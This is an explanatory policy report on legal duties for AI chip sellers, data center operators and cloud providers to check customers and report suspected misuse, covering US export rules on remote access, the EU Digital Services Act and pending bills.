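# Suspicious-Use Reporting by Cloud and Chip Suppliers: Triggers, Indicators and Protection for Legitimate Customers

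## What cloud and chip suppliers can see, and what a suspicion report is

Suspicious-use reporting is a legal duty on suppliers of AI computing power to tell a public authority when they know or suspect that a customer is misusing it. A supplier here is any company that sells AI chips or servers, runs a data center, or rents out computing power. The idea comes from banking, where banks must report suspected money laundering to a national authority without first having to prove it.

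The same idea has been extended to computing suppliers because the most advanced AI systems need tens of thousands of specialized chips, and few developers can afford to build the data centers that house them. Many rent instead, so a fairly small group of companies controls their access to the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks and to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding under government rules. The comparison holds only as far as a supplier can observe something worth reporting, which depends on where it sits in the supply chain between the chip designer and the user.

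### From chip designer to user

The supply chain begins with a chip designer, most often Nvidia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces three routes from there to customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The rest buy through distributors, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which rarely sell to users and instead supply smaller resellers scattered around the world.

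Each seller holds the usual sales records: the buyer's name, registration and address, often its financial statements, the purchase order and invoice, the number of chips, and the delivery address. Export records may also include a statement of who will use the goods and for what. Carriers and warehouses add tracking data and receipts. These records describe the next buyer in the chain, so a designer whose chips pass through a distributor and then a reseller may never learn who ends up using them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, holds Nvidia and the server builders responsible for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, although its guidance also forbids them to ignore warning signs.

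Smugglers can forge documents and sometimes fake the hardware too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group illegally shipped servers to China and set up non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

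Chip sellers see very little after delivery. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to BIS, compares chip sales with cloud rental. A chip seller controls the first destination, but it cannot monitor how the buyer uses the chips or switch them off. A cloud provider can recheck a customer's identity at any time, see how much computing the customer uses, and end the service. A chip seller therefore has to form any suspicion before shipping, while a cloud provider can do so over months. Nvidia has since begun developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies to Nvidia's servers, but this would not show what the chip is being used for.

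Some data center operators own the chips in their buildings. Others rent space to tenants who bring their own servers, and these operators know little beyond who the tenant is, how much power it draws and which network lines it orders. High, steady power use suggests heavy computing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

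Cloud providers hold far more data than chip suppliers. Their basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processors, storage and networks over the internet and chooses what to run on them. Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers hold into five groups, based on conversations with large and small providers and on their privacy policies.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
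|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
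| Content of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are hard to falsify because a customer who wants more chips has to ask for them. They also allow a rough estimate of how much computing the customer has done:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak in use × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second (about the rating of Nvidia's H100), and runs them at 40 percent of that peak. The total is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 that the US government set in 2023 as its first threshold for a very large training run. This total is only an upper limit for any single job, because it could come from one big training run, a dozen small ones, or a finished model answering the public's questions. The bill would look similar in each case. Software can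 try to tell these uses apart, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) did so with some success on simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

### Why the provider cannot read the work

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reviews the technical documentation and contract terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers. All three encrypt stored data or let customers do so, and customers can keep the encryption keys themselves. All three also sell confidential computing, which protects data in a sealed-off part of the hardware while the chip processes it, so that the provider's staff cannot see it. The contracts also restrict access. Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent unless the law compels it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process data to "provide, secure, and monitor"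 its services.

These barriers differ in strength. A statute or court order can override a provider's promise not to read customer data, but a provider cannot hand over a key it never held. For customers who leave their keys with the provider and do not pay for confidential computing, "cannot read" partly means "has agreed not to read". A legislature could change the limits that rest on such agreements, though this would somewhat weaken the trust on which the business depends. The technical limits would change only if providers redesigned their products.

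To get around the problem, researchers have proposed having the hardware certify a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, and disclose nothing else. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such techniques in commercial use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still says that monitoring content may require technical advances where customers rent hardware to run their own models.

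Some rental arrangements let a provider see even less. A provider ordinarily divides its servers into virtual machines and runs its own software, the hypervisor, beneath the customer's. The hypervisor lets it measure how hard each chip is working. In bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine and controls all the software on it, so the provider loses most of its measurements from inside the machine. It still has the billing records, the power readings and control of the network. Large AI jobs tend to run on single-tenant machines anyway, so bare metal is an easy choice for the customers a regulator would most like to understand.

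Resale can also hide the customer's name. A cloud reseller buys capacity from a large provider and sells it on, so the provider's records may show only the reseller. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, attackers hide behind several layers of resellers. They also buy stolen logins to dormant accounts, or open new accounts and abandon them before anyone can investigate.

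A customer can also split its work among several providers, so that each sees only a modest-sized tenant. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would work for the very largest training runs. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing power of the last, so a developer trying to stay below a limit set just above today's models would need more than ten providers with enough chips to spare. This argument is good for the largest runs but doesn't apply to much smaller ones, because a few hundred chips are easy to find. Some providers also watch less closely than others. An Atlantic Council (2026) brief on cloud security warns that the newer AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the established ones. An AI developer that owns its data centers has no outside supplier, so Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal use, backed by whistleblower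 schemes or direct inspection.

### What counts as misuse

Proposals for a reporting duty are meant to address several harms, and a supplier that could detect one of them may be unable to detect another.

Diversion of controlled chips means a permitted buyer passes them on to a forbidden one. Chip sellers, server builders and distributors have the best chance of noticing, because the evidence is in orders, addresses and ownership. Training for a barred party does not require smuggling, because a company that could not buy the chips can rent them from abroad while they stay in a lawful data center. BIS (2026) issued a rule against this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, advanced chips need a license if they serve a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters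 or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The cloud provider is best placed to notice this kind of use, if it can find out who owns its customer.

A cyberattacker, by contrast, may need only a cheap virtual server, which makes foreign traffic appear to come from inside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald concede that the computing needed for weapons work, such as designing DNA sequences for a biological weapon, "may not be exceptionally large", so a determined group could find enough at home or through smuggling. Using AI to hunt for flaws in other people's software might take more, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says it is unclear whether even that would stand out among a provider's ordinary customers.

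The last misuse is the bulk copying of another company's model. The copier opens many accounts under false names, asks the model huge numbers of questions, and trains a new model on the answers. The company that sells access to the original model can see the accounts and the questions, but its cloud provider sees only that the servers are busy. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so a reporting duty based on that definition would not cover the companies that can see these accounts. It might still lead to a report on the copier later, when the copier rents chips to train the new model.

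### Four kinds of duty

A suspicion report is a report that a supplier makes to an authority because it knows or suspects wrongdoing. For example, a small furniture importer might rent two thousand AI chips and pay through an unrelated company in another country. No single fact is unlawful, but together they would make a careful employee suspicious, and a supplier with a duty to report suspicions would have to tell the authority. Heim and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement to protect privacy, in which a provider would report only when it had "reasonable grounds to suspect" a violation, instead of sending all its measurements to the government.

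A supplier files a threshold report whenever a number passes a set limit, whether or not it suspects anything. For example, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, regardless of who owned it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

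Incident reports concern something that has already gone wrong, usually in the reporter's own systems. Under a cyber incident law that Congress passed in 2022, for example, a critical infrastructure company must notify the government of a serious break-in. The company reports as a victim and does not have to judge any customer.

Customer checks, often called know your customer (KYC), come before the sale and need not lead to a report. A server builder that looks up a buyer's owners and compares them with the US list of restricted companies is doing KYC. The checks still matter for suspicion reports, because a supplier that does not know what its customer claims to be has little to compare the customer's behavior with.

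Actual proposals combine these kinds. In January 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a rule under which cloud providers would report a foreign customer's training of a large model if the model had capabilities "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A provider can measure a model's size but has to judge whether it could be used maliciously, and Lu objects that the draft never explained how to make that judgment. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the government make the judgment by publishing profiles of "high-risk" customers, and that providers report customers who match them.

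The difference between measurement and judgment matters legally in the United States. Lu argues that the government can probably require providers to disclose objective figures, such as hours and processing power, but that requiring subjective assessments raises free-speech problems. She is also more comfortable with requiring providers to report what they already know than with requiring them to investigate. Federal law makes the same distinction for child sexual abuse material, which online platforms must report when they discover it but need not search for. Suspicion is harder to classify because it involves more judgment than reporting a figure but less certainty than knowledge.

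### Too narrow or too broad

A reporting duty that is too narrow misses misuse, while one that is too broad sends the authority more reports than it can read and gives honest customers a reason to go elsewhere. Both risks of a broad duty are realistic. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough to fix this. Critics have already argued that KYC for cloud services is incompatible with privacy rules, and Egan and Heim worry that heavy American restrictions would move business to providers in other countries.

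Proposals in this literature usually regulate customers by size. Egan and Heim, and later Heim and colleagues, would cover only the few customers who use enough computing to train a leading model. This keeps the burden low and suits cases where a barred company trains a large model on rented chips. It does much less about attack servers or weapons research, where a small customer may be the dangerous one. A suspicion report is attractive in these cases because it can be filed on a customer of any size. But it depends on staff working out what the customer is trying to do from a name, a bill and a power reading.

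## What suppliers must report now, and what has been proposed

The main US rules for AI chips require suppliers to check their customers, apply for licenses and file routine reports, but not to tell the government when they suspect a customer. The European Union does require cloud companies to report suspicions, but only about crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. One US bill would come close to requiring suspicion reports from chip exporters, and a 2024 US proposal would have required cloud providers to file reports based partly on measurement and partly on judgment.

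| Instrument | Who is bound | What the authority receives, and when | Kind of duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, section 744.24 | Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips for certain data centers | A license application, before the transaction or change of use | License and customer checks | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| BIS rule, five-country exemption | Sellers to US-headquartered companies in those countries | Regular reports on the sales | Routine reporting | In force since November 19, 2026 |
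| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | The suspicion and all relevant information, promptly | Suspicion report | In force since February 17, 2024 |
| Commerce Department proposal on IaaS | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | A report on foreign AI training, within 15 days | Customer checks and a mixed report | Proposed January 2024; not final when its AI order fell in January 2025 |
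| Chip Security Act | Holders of chip export licenses | Credible information of diversion or tampering, promptly | Close to a suspicion report | Bill introduced May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | No supplier directly | Nothing | New licensing power for BIS | Bill passed by the House in January 2026 |

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to US export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The regulations controlled where a chip went and who received it, but not who logged in to it afterwards.

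The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), narrows that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule does not copy the banking model, in which American banks send suspicious activity reports to an office within the Treasury.

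The rule rarely uses the term "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced it in US rules with "super intelligence", or "SI". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip. "Super intelligence" here does not have its older meaning of a machine far more capable than any human.

The central provision, section 744.24, requires a license for chips that data centers use to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China ("restricted customers"). The requirement applies when the party exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips has "knowledge" (a term with a special legal meaning) of that use. BIS decides applications case by case.

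The rule applies to chip sellers because they export. It also applies to data center operators that already own their chips and export nothing, because US export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody moves the item. For example, an operator in Malaysia that stops serving a local bank and starts renting the same chips to a Chinese developer has made a transfer and may need a license for it. Morrison Foerster notes that this is true whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. The rule also covers servers built abroad with American chips, even if most of the machine is foreign, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content does not apply.

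The same legal design seems to leave a gap inside the United States. A data center in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States and rents them to a Chinese company does not export or re-export them, or transfer them within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the restrictions apply to shipments to "overseas data centers". A restricted customer may therefore face fewer obstacles renting chips in Virginia than in Malaysia, unless another rule bars that customer by name.

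The rule also calls for "robust due diligence" by data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters into any direct or indirect ownership or control of the customer by persons in the listed places. This inquiry is wider than the license test, which depends on where a company is headquartered. A Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder might need no license, but its supplier would still have to identify the shareholder and assess what the holding meant.

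None of this requires suppliers to report suspicions. A supplier that learns enough to trigger section 744.24 can apply for a license or turn the customer away. If it turns the customer away, it has complied and does not have to tell BIS. The customer can then try another data center, whose staff won't know about the refusal. BIS has long welcomed voluntary tips, and in 2023 its head of enforcement promised that companies that reported other people's violations would get credit in any later case against them. By contrast, an American bank that financed a chip purchase and found it suspicious would generally have to report it.

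### How much computing is "significant"?

The limit is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bits stops a designer from escaping the limit by changing the number format. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and about 758 chips reach the limit. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 36,000, and about 333 chips reach the limit. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so a customer would cross the limit with its 95th H100 server or its 42nd B200 server.

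These numbers are small by AI developers' standards. The 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for a computing cluster was 10^20 operations per second. Reaching it would take about 100,000 H100s, which is more than 100 times 758 H100s. At 40 percent of peak performance, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the order treated as a very large training run.

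The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same TPP. A cluster at the new limit could still supply those hours in about five months. The rule therefore keeps restricted customers from renting the capacity needed for leading models. It slows, but does not prevent, the training of models like those DeepSeek built two years ago. The limit applies to capacity regardless of time, so a customer with 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, while a customer with 700 for three years does not.

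Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one unit. An operator therefore cannot get round the limit just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Operators with several sites may have to keep the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest.

It is less clear whether access is counted separately for each customer or added up across customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to access for "companies", which could mean a combined one. Two unrelated Chinese firms with 500 H100s each in one building would be under the limit if counted separately and over it if counted together. The law firm says companies should comment on both the limit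 and the counting method.

Splitting the work between unrelated suppliers looks easier. If a customer rents 700 H100s from each of three providers whose sites are not linked, each provider sees a customer under the limit. Three separate clusters are less suitable than one for training a single large model, but they are adequate for running a finished model for users or training several smaller ones. Only someone with information from all three providers could notice the split, and section 744.24 gives nobody that information.

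### Exceptions, deadlines and existing customers

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops use to choose which products to show and social media companies use to rank posts. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security. Suppliers will find this exception hard to check because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models. A cloud provider that cannot read a customer's work has to rely on the contract, the customer's own description and what its measurements suggest. A customer that describes its use truthfully at first can also use the machines for something else later.

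Data centers that already served restricted customers above the limit on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they may, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". On this wording, an operator must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it, and the agency that decides applications is already stretched. An operator that applies also identifies itself, its customer and the size of the service, so the deadline will produce something like a one-time disclosure of existing large tenants, though only from operators that apply.

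The legality of what those operators did before November is disputed. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that advanced chips "for" a company with headquarters in China needed a license wherever they went, under a requirement that predated 2025. The same guidance was more lenient toward bona fide data center operators with existing operations. The November rule then made claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator that now volunteers information about an old customer might be describing its own violation, so it has a reason to say little.

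### Reports on sales in five countries

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. A seller does not need this license if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports the sale.

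Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that a new section 743.10 requires monthly reports, with the first reporting cycle starting on December 1, 2026. A monthly timetable would suit the purpose, but sellers should take the dates from the regulation because an investment newsletter is a weak source for compliance deadlines.

This is routine reporting, and it is useful because BIS can compare reports from different companies. If a US company tells BIS that it has 4,000 chips in Johor and the sellers have reported 6,000, someone should ask about the difference. BIS might not discover this from suspicion reports alone, because each seller may have seen nothing odd.

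However, the records go to Washington, and the governments of the five countries may not have them. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia had to ask the United States who was importing the chips. Less than two weeks after the rule took effect, the Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani said his authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. Lacking these records is more awkward for the governments because BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

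### Checks and reports attached to particular licenses

BIS can also attach duties to individual licenses, so two suppliers of the same chip can have different obligations. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set conditions for much of the world through a general system of country limits. The November rule formally repealed it, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks remain in agreements with single countries and in individual licenses. For instance, when the administration announced approvals for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

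The clearest published example concerns China itself. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for some chips and began to consider them case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* puts the limit at a TPP below 21,000, which includes Nvidia's H200 but not the B200. One condition in the Federal Register, a precursor to the November rule, is that the company receiving the chips must run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. Another caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

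The remote-access condition relies on the operator of a data center in China, far from BIS inspectors, to do the checking. It is a promise to prevent misuse and does not by itself oblige the Chinese operator to report an attempt. An operator with a large suspicious customer would have a commercial reason, and perhaps a political one, not to report it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers chip factories. Many chip companies design chips and pay a factory to make them, so a sanctioned developer might place orders through an innocent-looking design firm. The rule lets factories treat "authorized" designers more favorably than unknown ones, in return for additional checks and quarterly reports (section 743.9(b), according to ArentFox Schiff). These reports are also due on a fixed schedule.

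### The European duty to report suspicion

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest rule now in force to a duty on cloud and chip suppliers to report suspicious use. The act is a general law on online services, written mainly for social media and marketplaces, and most of its provisions have applied since February 17, 2024. Article 18 applies to providers of "hosting services", which store information at a customer's request, with no exemption for small companies. The act's introduction lists cloud computing as a hosting service.

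The duty arises when a provider becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" that a crime threatening somebody's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The provider must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. That state can be the one where the suspected crime takes place, or where the suspect or the victim lives. A provider that cannot identify the state concerned may report to the authorities of its home state in the EU, to Europol (the EU's police agency), or to both.

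Suppose a cloud provider in Ireland is investigating an unpaid bill and finds an unencrypted folder with plans to release a toxin in a Paris station. It must tell the French authorities. It does not have to prove that the customer meant the plans seriously, or work out which French offense they would be. If the customer had encrypted the folder and kept the key, the provider would probably have learned nothing about the plans and had nothing to report. The Digital Services Act forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor what customers store, so a provider reports what it happens to discover.

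The article is a poor fit for most misuse of AI chips. It covers weapons work by a terrorist group and might cover an attack on a hospital's computers, since patients could die. A Chinese company would not threaten anyone's life or safety merely by training a language model on rented chips in Frankfurt, nor would a developer merely by copying a competitor's model. The definition of hosting also limits which suppliers must report. It plainly includes a cloud provider that stores its customers' data. But a landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling to a tenant with its own servers does not store the tenant's information in any ordinary sense, and a company that sells chips certainly does not.

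Europe also has no single office to receive the reports. A bank reports its suspicions to one national unit, which can compare them with reports from other banks. Under Article 18, cloud providers report to whichever police force or court authority the case seems to concern, so two providers that each hold part of the evidence may well report to different countries. This is sensible in an emergency, because local police can act fastest, but much less useful against a customer who spreads slow preparations over several clouds.

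### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have done more to fill the gap inside the United States than the November 2026 rule does. It would have applied to US providers of infrastructure as a service and, through them, to foreign companies that resell their capacity. Each provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and certify its customer identification program to the department every year.

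Only foreign customers were subject to the full checks, but providers would have had to ask everyone opening an account at least some of the new questions to find out who was foreign. Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification rules by setting up an approved program to deter abuse of their services. This option favored companies with large security teams.

The separate duty on AI would have applied to a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have had to file a report with the department within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would have had to identify the customer, give the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and chips, and explain how the customer protected the finished model.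 A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to tell its American provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

A provider could have filled in some of these fields from its billing records, but it would have had to ask the customer about others, such as security practices. The customer would then have known that the government was about to receive a report. This does no harm in a routine filing but could ruin a covert inquiry. The duty would have applied even without suspicion of wrongdoing, for example to an honest European laboratory training a capable model.

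The proposal rested on two executive orders. The identification program came from an order that President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, and the AI report came from President Biden's order of October 2023. The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule had appeared when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A new version of the identification program could still rest on the 2021 order, but a new version of the AI report would need a different legal basis.

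In September 2024, BIS made a companion proposal that based reporting on numerical thresholds and left almost nothing to judgment. American companies would have had to report every quarter if they were developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if they had a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would have learned where the largest clusters were, but not who rented smaller ones. This proposal also depended on the order that Trump revoked.

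### Two bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House the same month. The best-known part of the bill would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export. The part that matters here is a duty to notify. Anyone with a license or other authorization to export such chips would have to report promptly to the head of BIS on obtaining "credible information" of any of these events:

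- a chip is somewhere other than the place stated in the license application;
- someone has diverted it to a different user;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by deceiving the location check.

The bill as introduced gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to impose the duty. Exporters would have to report credible information without waiting for proof, but would not have to report every suspicion. An anonymous email calling a reseller "dodgy" would hardly be credible information, but a failed location check together with an unanswered request for photographs of the servers probably would be. Exporters can also check what they learn against the license, so they do not have to guess what a customer is trying to build.

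The bill's reporting duty and location checks depend on each other. Chip sellers normally learn very little after delivery, so without location checks, they would mostly report rumors of diversion. The checks would regularly give sellers facts to report, but would also create false leads whenever a network fault or a legitimate move between buildings affected the reading.

The duty would apply only to the license holder. A cloud provider in Singapore might know that a shell company has taken over one of its tenants, but it would not have to notify BIS unless it held an authorization itself. The November rule makes this limit a little less serious, because exports to five more countries now need licenses and more companies will hold them. If a sale is exempt because the buyer is American, it would be unclear whether the exemption counts as an "authorization", though Congress could clarify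 this with a single line.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the export regulations, so that BIS could control a foreign person's remote use of a chip as it controls a shipment. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the current version in April 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. By March, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) was treating the bill as something for exporters' compliance departments to consider.

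BIS has since regulated much of the same conduct without the bill, by treating a new remote customer as a change in a chip's use. That method depends on a transfer of hardware abroad. The bill would let BIS regulate the customer's access itself, so it could cover the data center in Virginia. The bill would not require suppliers to report suspicions, but BIS commonly attaches record-keeping and reporting conditions to the licenses it grants, and clear authority over access would let it apply those conditions to more licenses.

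### Proposals for customer checks

In October 2023, days before President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to draft its rule, Egan and Heim published an early paper arguing for applying banks' customer checks to computing power. Their argument builds on the fact that a cloud provider keeps control over the computing power it rents out, whereas a chip seller loses control of its chips after a sale.

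Under the proposal, the government would have four tasks. It would set a limit that covers the development of the most advanced models and adjust it as technology changes. It would tell providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would create an office with enough technical skill to design and run the scheme with industry. It would also persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes, because a customer refused in one country can rent from a provider in another.

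The third task is still the most relevant. Reports are of little use to an office that cannot tell a normal training run from a strange one, and neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule creates a specialist body to read them. The first task has proved harder than it looked. A threshold that follows the leading models has to rise with them, but the November rule sets a fixed one far below them, because BIS is worried about who the customer is as well as how powerful the model will be.

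California nearly enacted its own customer checks in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, that September. The bill would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records, and be able to shut the work down. Assessing a customer's intentions is most of the work behind a suspicion report, but the bill did not require the operator to report a troubling assessment to anyone.

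Microsoft revived the idea in a December 2026 paper, proposing that cloud providers be required both to check customers and to file reports. The proposal is notable because Microsoft is one of the three largest providers and would be bound by the duty itself. But a company of that size already has identity checks and security staff, so its willingness is poor evidence of what the same duty would cost a new AI cloud with fifty employees.

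## Choosing what triggers the duty to report

A law of the kind Microsoft proposes would need a trigger, meaning the state of mind or measurable fact that makes a report compulsory. Existing laws supply five models. From narrowest to broadest, a supplier could have to report when:

- it actually knows that a customer is misusing its chips;
- it is aware of a high probability of misuse;
- it suspects misuse;
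- it has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse, whether or not anyone on its staff does;
- the customer passes a measurable limit.

The order is rough, because a limit catches many honest customers and misses any dishonest one who stays below it. Even before there is anything to report, the choice of trigger affects whether a supplier is better off knowing more or less about its customers.

### Actual knowledge

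A duty triggered only by actual knowledge of misuse suits suppliers and honest customers best, because staff never have to guess at a customer's motives and an innocent customer is very unlikely to be reported to the government. Its weakness is that a supplier largely controls what it knows. A cloud provider that never asks who is using its service through a reseller will rarely learn of misuse, and so will rarely have to report it. A competitor that does ask will have more work, more reports to file and probably fewer sales.

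Courts have long tried to close this loophole by treating deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. American lawyers call it willful blindness, and English lawyers call it blind-eye knowledge. *R v Da Silva* (2006), an English Court of Appeal judgment on money laundering, quotes Lord Scott's definition from a case about an unseaworthy ship. The person must suspect that certain facts exist and deliberately decide not to confirm them. The suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts", and even gross carelessness does not count.

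This would catch a provider that hears its new customer is a front for a sanctioned company in Shenzhen and then tells its staff to stop asking, but not one whose sign-up form has no question about ownership. A reporting law based on actual knowledge would therefore need separate rules on customer checks, or the suppliers that ask customers the fewest questions would have the lightest duties.

### Awareness of a high probability

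US export law defines "knowledge" more broadly. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers facts a person is sure of and also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts. The license requirement in the November 2026 rule depends on "knowledge" in this sense.

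The wording has been in the export rules since 1996, according to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, and in US anti-bribery law since 1988, where it helps prosecutors bring cases against companies that pay bribes through agents. A cloud provider that deals with its customer only through a reseller is in a similar position to a company that works through a distant agent.

The regulations set no numerical threshold for a "high probability". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not", as judged by a reasonable person in the exporter's situation. BIS argued that this would change little, because companies already treated a likely fact as a highly probable one. That is doubtful as a matter of language, since few people would call a 55 percent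 chance of rain a high probability. The definition in force still uses "high probability".

The 2004 proposal would also have encouraged exporters to report warning signs by protecting them from enforcement over any sign they resolved and reported to BIS before shipping. BIS expected to answer most of these reports within 45 days. But an exporter that refused a sale to a worrying customer would have gained nothing by reporting it, and those are the customers a reporting duty is most concerned with.

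Legislators also have to be careful with the phrase "reason to know", because U.S. rules use it in different ways. The U.S. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition from its rules on American investment abroad, lists it as a separate category after actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. In the export rules, it has the same definition as "know". If a law used the phrase without defining it, suppliers would not be sure whether they had to report facts they had failed to notice.

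BIS has recently relied more on the broad part of its definition. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on what the exporter had "reason to know", and calls it an escalation. Hughes Hubbard (2025) explains that BIS's May 2025 guidance for the chip industry relied on the same definition. One warning sign in that guidance is a cloud company that cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. Reed Smith (2025) reports that BIS also told companies to avoid "self-blinding", or arranging not to learn inconvenient facts. A chip seller can therefore no longer be confident that leaving a question off its form will protect it.

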